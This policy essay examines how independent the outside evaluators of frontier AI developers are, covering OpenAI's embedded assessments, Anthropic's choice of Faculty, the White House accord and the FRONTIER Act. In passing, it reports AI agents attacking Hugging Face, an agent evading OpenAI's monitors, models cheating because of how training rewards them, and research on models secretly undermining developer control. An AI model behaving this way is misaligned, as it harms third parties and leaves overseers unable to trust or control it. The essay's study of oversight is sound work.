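Supervisors revise guidance of this kind, but the definition is useful whatever they now require of banks. It needs some adapting, because it mainly describes people inside the bank. A bank's own checking team can open the files, and it can reach the managers who matter without publishing anything. Someone who checks an AI company from outside starts with no access at all. Independent challenge to a frontier developer therefore has more parts:

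- skill, so that the checkers can tell a real problem from a harmless oddity;
- access to the models, records and people that would reveal a problem;
- pay that doesn't depend on what they find;
- selection by someone other than the company, or some protection against losing the work after an unwelcome report;
- freedom to publish;
- power to make the findings count, either their own or that of somebody who reads the report.

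Strength in one part of independence can sometimes make up for weakness in another. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, kept its reports secret, but its members knew that a public regulator could close their plants. American AI developers have no such regulator, so their evaluators depend much more on publishing their findings. Lack of access is harder to make up for, because an honest report by someone who saw the wrong files is still misleading.

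### Who pays the checker, and who picks him

The best evidence on pay and selection comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

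The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers later repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract no attention. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

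The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another) compared with plants under the old system. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This suggests that the regulator's power to act on a report mattered too. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the pay or the repeat checks.

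Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. These companies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the bond's seller usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold bonds backed by thousands of home loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could try another. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day. Agencies eventually downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

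That doesn't prove the fees caused the bad grades, because many people who weren't paid by the banks also misjudged the housing market. There is better evidence from the 1970s, when Moody's charged the sellers of bonds for a few years while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that Moody's graded the same bonds higher on average during that period. After Standard & Poor's began charging sellers in 1974, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to new securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and sellers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

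The best-known AI evaluators are only partly independent of the companies whose models they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But the companies decide who gets that access. METR could assess the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement because anyone can download them, but it has assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. An evaluator that upsets one of these companies may lose the access it needs to do its work.

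### Six days at OpenAI

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had already shown the limits of such partnerships. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. Readers could trust that METR believed what it wrote, but they couldn't know what, if anything, OpenAI had asked it to leave out.

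After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The visit was planned to last two days. After their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, it invited them back for another two days. Their second report said the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them for two more days and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

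This reflects both well and badly on OpenAI. It could have refused the later visits, and the investigators praised its openness. They eventually got about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But a team that accepted the first batch of data, or was too polite to complain, would have published a worse report without knowing it.

OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators could answer. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message board that staff had seen in late May. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) lists other matters that the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread, how good the company's own investigation was, and whether its planned remedies would help. The investigators could therefore explain well why the agents had behaved as they did, but could not tell the public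 whether OpenAI had handled them competently.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

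In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and it was honest of them to disclose this. But the same pressure distorted the Gujarat auditors' readings, except that there it came from the risk of losing future fees instead of future access. It affected Wijk and colleagues even though they were unpaid and seem to have intended to be fair.

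According to The Decoder, METR proposed a different arrangement for future incidents. Companies would track them systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei added that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Such evaluators would have been much better placed than the team that spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

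Evaluators quickly said what they thought the promise should mean. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, set out five conditions on 18 September. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

First, evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and their payment should not depend on their findings. Second, each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Third, evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and serve only to protect intellectual property,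 customers, privacy, security or public safety.

The two remaining conditions deal with the pressure that METR and Redwood described. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by letting their funding lapse. Evaluators should also have the same access for their work as the company's senior staff who assess the same risks, including private conversations with employees.

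Four days later OpenAI published its own version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI named four areas for testing and seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings appear. Computer security researchers have long followed a similar custom, because announcing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers. The custom needs a deadline, because otherwise a company can keep an embarrassing finding quiet by delaying the repair.

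Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. On a plain reading, the letter's first condition rules out this kind of business relationship.

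If Faculty's specialists found that Claude was unsafe to deploy, they would be criticising a product that their parent company, Accenture, helps clients to adopt. That is a conflict of interest, even though the specialists may well be excellent and Accenture is so large that Claude can account for only a small part of its income. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", which is a good argument for choosing one without that relationship.

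### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to gain significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and preventing an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. They said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

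Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

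The companies' answers narrow the disagreement but don't end it. Anthropic reasonably worries that new evaluators are more likely to misread a complicated system. A right to comment on their reports would address that, because evaluators usually want to correct factual mistakes. A right to approve reports also lets the company stop one that is correct, and it gives Anthropic the most control over the firms with the least reputation to lose and the least experience of standing up to a developer. If Faculty counts as a new firm, the approval rule would apply to the first evaluator that Anthropic chose.

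OpenAI's answer depends on what it treats as confidential. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company might consider its method of rewarding a model in training one of its most valuable secrets, and that method might also be why the model cheats.

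By the week in mid-November when OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators, it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the three said after their dismissal that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak wrote that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" what Altman had offered in September. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them over embedded evaluation, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But evaluators depend on insiders to help them find the right files, and the remaining employees will have noticed that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who did this for METR and Redwood.

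### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a different job: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The word "some" makes this promise different from the September one, and the terms vary considerably between evaluators.

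Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might secretly work against their developers, has the longest stay. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. The team will ask whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke a model into doing so, whether this has happened during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms at length. Under them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

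Apollo's conversations with OpenAI's staff are more restricted. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If another employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool failed for a weekend. If the logs show the failure, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. This guards against silent censorship but does little for an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her employer knowing.

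METR will examine what went wrong in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look in particular for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model saved during training. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors. In October METR had published a more ambitious proposal, in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

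Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Of the outside checkers, it has published the fullest account of its terms. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment and that OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

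Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second exception matters because the model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was internal. If Transluce found something alarming about a model like that, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the finding, but the public would not.

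Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer known as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, which is a good reason to do it. But it is harder to justify calling it an independent assessment, because someone who helps fix a model is partly judging their own work when they assess it.

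The table sets these arrangements, and the two earlier ones, against the parts of independent challenge.

| Arrangement | Skill | Access | Pay and selection | Freedom to publish | Power to make findings count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Specialists in AI agents, who had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI tools | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts, questions fixed in advance | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use; OpenAI invited them | Free to describe scope and terms; OpenAI could redact anything else not public | Publicity |
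| Faculty at Anthropic | Commercial AI specialists | Still under discussion in October | Anthropic chose a subsidiary of its commercial partner | Anthropic may approve reports if it treats Faculty as a new firm | Still under discussion in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Specialists in deceptive behaviour by models | Six people for four months; selected models and records, approved staff | OpenAI chose Apollo | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain | Can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding |
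| METR at OpenAI, November | Specialists in AI agents | One very large training run and its records | No fee, as a matter of policy; OpenAI chose METR | After OpenAI removes confidential information | Publicity |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Specialists in testing models' behaviour | Six weeks; a few models, selected tests and transcripts | No fee; OpenAI approves each team member | Controls its text, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | Full report goes to a board committee |
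| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists in models' inner workings | Internal models and training runs | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Will publish some findings | OpenAI's researchers can act on its findings directly |

The arrangements do best on skill, but the Hugging Face investigation shows a limit even there. Greenblatt and his colleagues had far more transcripts than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse them. He later wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details, or were wrong or overconfident. An evaluator with four months will have more time to check such work, but also more to read.

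How evaluators are selected is the weakest part in every row. Each company chose its own evaluators, as the factories did under the old system in Gujarat. Nobody assigns evaluators to developers at random or from a public list. OpenAI's use of four organisations helps a little, because the company would find it harder to explain dropping one after a critical report while keeping the other three.

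None of the evaluators can order a developer to do anything, so the effect of their findings depends on who acts on them. Transluce's direct route to a board committee is valuable and resembles what the bank supervisors meant by influence, but the committee belongs to the organisation that the report is about. Publicity can sometimes be enough. Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold five days after METR published findings suggesting that it had, although Anthropic gave its own reasons. ITPro reports that in the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. In a case like that, a court can order a company to hand over documents, which none of the four evaluators can do.

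### How close are the evaluators to the industry?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators lack independence even before they sign an agreement, because they are tied to AI companies through donors, charitable foundations and staff who move back and forth. He mainly criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation, which he thinks has obvious gaps. Transluce will use this standard to report its terms.

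One question in AEF-1 asks whether any of the evaluation staff currently work for the company they are assessing or for its direct competitors. It doesn't cover jobs they recently left, past consulting or job offers they are considering. Bak-Coleman gives two examples. An evaluator on METR's November study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question was "No". A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR helped with a report that covered OpenAI, but this wasn't in the report's checklist.

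Scientific journals have stricter standards. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss recommendations affected by their ties to a company, but they may not vote on them. Ties to a competitor of the company whose drug is under review also count.

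That last rule would matter for Goodfire, which has links to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, and it suggests that the founders care about something besides money. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't stop it from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

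Bak-Coleman shows that the standard would miss conflicts of interest, but not that any of these conflicts changed a report. The METR study he mentions fits his argument poorly, since it reached a conclusion that Anthropic had been resisting. His source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks.

The field's small size also limits what a stricter rule could achieve. Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer or alongside one, and barring all of them would leave independent evaluators who can't do the job. The EU faced the same problem when it set aside its conflict-of-interest rules for its AI standards committee. But the gaps Bak-Coleman describes are easy to close. An evaluator can disclose where its staff have worked in the past four years, and anyone negotiating for a job can step aside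 until the report is out.

He also points out that evaluators know a company may not invite them back, a problem no disclosure rule can solve. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, made the same point to Reuters, saying that evaluators have privileged access and "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

### The companies' reasons

OpenAI can fairly say that access on this scale is new. It has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but in most of them the testers used a model remotely. Transluce confirms that its staff will see internal information that outside evaluators generally haven't had. A year earlier, an outsider who wanted to know how OpenAI checked its models for deception would have had to rely on what the company published. Mowshowitz criticizes the terms but thinks people should be pleased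 that OpenAI is giving this access at all, when no one forced it to.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, the group that investigated the agents' use of a German wiki, compared the terms with what OpenAI had promised. She pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. An employee would normally have Slack and could talk to colleagues who weren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

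OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It is right that no law or industry agreement sets the terms, and the White House accord it signed in September doesn't specify how evaluators should work. But the evaluators had published their five conditions two months before the November agreements, so OpenAI had a standard available and chose to offer less.

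Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Its signatories called their conditions a minimum for credible evaluation, but Transluce then agreed to a pilot that doesn't meet them. He had a sensible reason, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator who insists on everything at once may get nothing. A company that knows evaluators face this risk can offer all of them slightly less than the minimum and still find one who accepts.

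The need to protect secrets is the best reason for limits on outside evaluators. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars finding out how to train a model well, and evaluators who later work elsewhere could pass on what they learned, even by accident. Some findings are dangerous. A report explaining exactly how an agent had evaded OpenAI's monitors would help anyone who wanted another agent to do the same. Customers' data also need protection.

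These reasons justify some redactions, but they don't settle who should decide on them. The September letter would allow redactions only for a few listed purposes and for a limited time. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of "other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator could learn. OpenAI seems to have used a similar right with restraint in August, since Wijk and colleagues found mutually acceptable wording for what it removed. But it was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a company planning to go public could be less restrained with a report that threatened its share price.

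## Can developers' knowledge be used without giving them the power to make the rules?

Apollo Research needs OpenAI's approval to interview OpenAI's engineers because no law gives evaluators better terms. A legislature could set those terms itself without knowing how to train a model. It is harder to write rules that use what developers know about their systems while someone else makes the final decisions.

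By late 2026 governments and researchers had proposed four main ways to use developers' knowledge without giving them the power to make the rules. Companies can make public voluntary commitments. A law can state a duty and leave developers to work out how to meet it. The state can license private regulators, or public bodies can regulate AI directly, using their own experts. In practice most schemes combine these, and even the strictest leave developers a good deal of discretion.

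### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

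The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four promises that each company made. The first is to have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend). The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. This is the only clause about what regulation should achieve, and it lists dangers without saying how much risk is acceptable.

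The second promise is to have an internal team make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The third is to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could find that weak controls were operating as intended. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

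The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. In December they set deadlines with the White House. CNA reports that each company will hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards for those controls exist.

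The National Law Review points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, no agency supervising it and no penalty for breaking it. The accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, how auditors should run their tests or whether the public will see their reports.

The Cato Institute is more hopeful, arguing that because the promises are public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke them. It also approves of the freedom to choose an auditor without a government license, and expects the auditor's report to help courts tell recklessness from honest mistakes.

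The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, but this works best when the company has made a specific promise. If a company announces that it will hire an auditor by December and doesn't, anyone can see that the announcement was false. It is much harder to prove that its controls weren't "robust", and Cato itself asks who would decide whether they were. A company that worries about the FTC therefore has a reason to make its promises as few and as vague as possible.

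Cato also thinks the vagueness could hurt the companies. Since the accord doesn't define the government's powers, officials could punish a developer they disliked with little justification. Cato cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. It adds that a new company could ignore the accord, and that small companies had no say when the large ones agreed on what might become the industry's standard.

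Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, a company's assurance that its controls are working becomes less reliable each year, and the company itself has less reason to trust it.

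### A duty instead of a method

In principle-based law, the legislature states a result or a duty in general terms, and each company decides how to meet it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a principle in this sense, unlike an ordinary rule such as a speed limit.

Offshore oil drilling is a developed example. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that it has identified the major hazards and controlled them. The risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable, which in British law means that an operator must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

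The operator of an offshore platform writes its safety case, the argument that the platform is safe, because the operator knows the platform best. But it may not operate the platform until the public regulator has accepted the case, and it has to go back to the regulator before making a major change. Anthropic's safety framework also calls for an argument instead of fixed tests, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is good enough.

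There are three good reasons to regulate AI this way. First, a general duty still applies when new models arrive, which answers much of Gavoor's complaint about technical definitions in statutes. The National Law Review similarly argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. Second, a duty also covers dangers that nobody foresaw, so a developer that finds a new one can't use the lack of a specific rule as an excuse. Third, a legislature is less likely to demand something technically impossible if it leaves the method to people who know what is possible. For example, Eric Schmidt's objection to the European rule on explanations wouldn't apply to a duty to make AI decisions open to challenge.

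The main drawback is that a company may not learn whether its controls were adequate until a regulator or a court tells it, perhaps after an accident. Large companies can hire lawyers to reduce that uncertainty, but small ones may have to be more cautious.

Principle-based law also requires more expertise from regulators than its supporters sometimes suggest. An inspector can enforce a speed limit with a radar gun, but to reject a safety case she has to understand the argument well enough to find its flaws. Without inspectors who can do this, developers in practice decide what their own duties are.

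The German bank supervisors struggled partly because they had so many models to check. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and each releases a few important ones a year, so a well-staffed regulator could read every safety case in full.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to supply technical expertise without waiting for the government to hire it. Licensed private regulators would compete for AI companies' business by finding cheaper and better ways to meet objectives that the government sets. Officials would only have to judge whether a regulator meets those objectives, and could withdraw its licence if it doesn't. The regulators could draw on developers' knowledge by inspecting the companies and hiring their former employees.

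Dean Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary variant. Developers could choose to submit to a government-licensed private body. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a similar advantage in injury cases.

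This gives companies a strong reason to join, since nobody knows how courts will treat such lawsuits. But it limits the right to sue for injured people, who had no part in the agreement. For example, a bus driver who fell ill in an epidemic that someone caused with a model's help could no longer sue the developer for ordinary carelessness.

The most detailed version of licensing so far is in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June discussion draft that would have had the director of CAISI license "independent verification organizations". The July bill gives this job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The idea of such organisations owes much to Fathom, a group that campaigns for them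 and welcomed the bill.

The requirement to hire a verifier would apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework and precautions were adequate. Judging adequacy is harder than the task of the accord's auditors, who need only check whether controls are operating as intended.

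The verifier would also have a much stronger position than the evaluators OpenAI took on in November. On request, the developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier must describe any serious limit on that access in its report. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to negotiate the wording first. The developer publishes a redacted version, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

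However, the bill leaves the verifier to make a value judgement rather than a technical one, because it defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anthropic's own policy involves the same kind of judgement. A legislature that wanted to set the goals itself would have to specify more than this.

### Will developers shop for a lenient regulator?

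Keller Scholl has objected that firms in a regulatory market will choose the least demanding private regulator. The small number of customers makes this worse. Suppose six developers are large enough to need a verifier and three verifiers serve two each. If a verifier tells a customer to delay a model for six months and the customer leaves for a more relaxed competitor, the verifier loses half its income and the competitor's income rises by half. The risk of that loss can affect a verifier's judgement even if it isn't corrupt, as the factory auditors in Gujarat showed.

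Supporters of licensing answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Fathom writes that the government could revoke the licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke it if models that the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough. A verifier can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good reason to record the problems it finds.

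The threat of revoking a verifier's licence depends on somebody finding out that the verifier was wrong. That is fairly easy if a model's filters fail every week, but very hard for dangers that have never materialised, such as an engineered epidemic. If such an epidemic revealed the error, losing the licence would be trivial compared with the harm.

Repeat checks like those in the Gujarat trial would help more, because they can be done before a disaster. The bill allows them by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers were.

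The bill doesn't copy the other half of the Gujarat reform, because each developer would still choose its verifier and pay it directly. Congress could add random assignment and central payment without changing anything else in the bill, which would remove most of developers' opportunity to shop for a lenient verifier.

It would also weaken the competition that is supposed to make private regulators better than public ones. Verifiers that can't win customers have less reason to develop cheaper tests, but the cost of testing matters little to developers that spend billions of dollars on each generation of models. Verifiers could still compete for their licences by showing the government that their tests find problems that others miss.

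The bill also protects verifiers too much from lawsuits. People harmed by a model couldn't sue its verifier for carelessness, only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small organisation might refuse to assess frontier models because one mistake could bankrupt it. But with it, a careless verifier has little to fear except losing its licence. Congress could instead have required verifiers to carry insurance.

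### What governments can already do

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had applied for a year without penalties. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

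These are principles, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code after consulting developers and many others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. Companies that sign choose their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and must explain them to the Commission's AI Office.

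The Commission can check developers' claims by demanding documents, testing a model itself or through independent experts, and asking for access to the source code. A panel of scientists can alert it to dangers. The Commission can also tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

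American state laws require less. Besides its rules on safety plans, California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a report needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

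The Illinois law, SB 315, requires more checking than California's. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, IAPP's *A view from DC* identified a requirement for independent third-party audits as its main distinguishing feature. As introduced in 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected complaints about them.

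The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. California used the same two figures in 2025, so Anthropic didn't invent the thresholds in its own draft bill.

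According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day for each violation. Under Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, the government would have to persuade a court before it could stop anything.

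The Secretary also wouldn't have to know how to make the model safe. The bill requires him to describe a remedy if one exists, but he may issue the order without one. This matters for the argument from expertise because someone can recognize a danger without knowing how to fix it, as when a fire officer closes a theatre without knowing how to rewire it.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trump will still be president. In early December, AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final bill.

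Trahan is already rewriting her bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits of companies whose AI systems help to build their successors. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new frontier safety duties, a provision its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under the revision.

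Technology companies have lobbied for a single national standard, and they reasonably argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive. But when the rule-makers may be wrong, having several sets of rules lets lawmakers compare the results. Illinois's audits could catch things that California's reports miss, for example, and Congress could copy whichever worked.

The table compares the main schemes.

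| Scheme | Who sets the ends | Who chooses the means | Who checks | Who can withdraw the power | Where developers' knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
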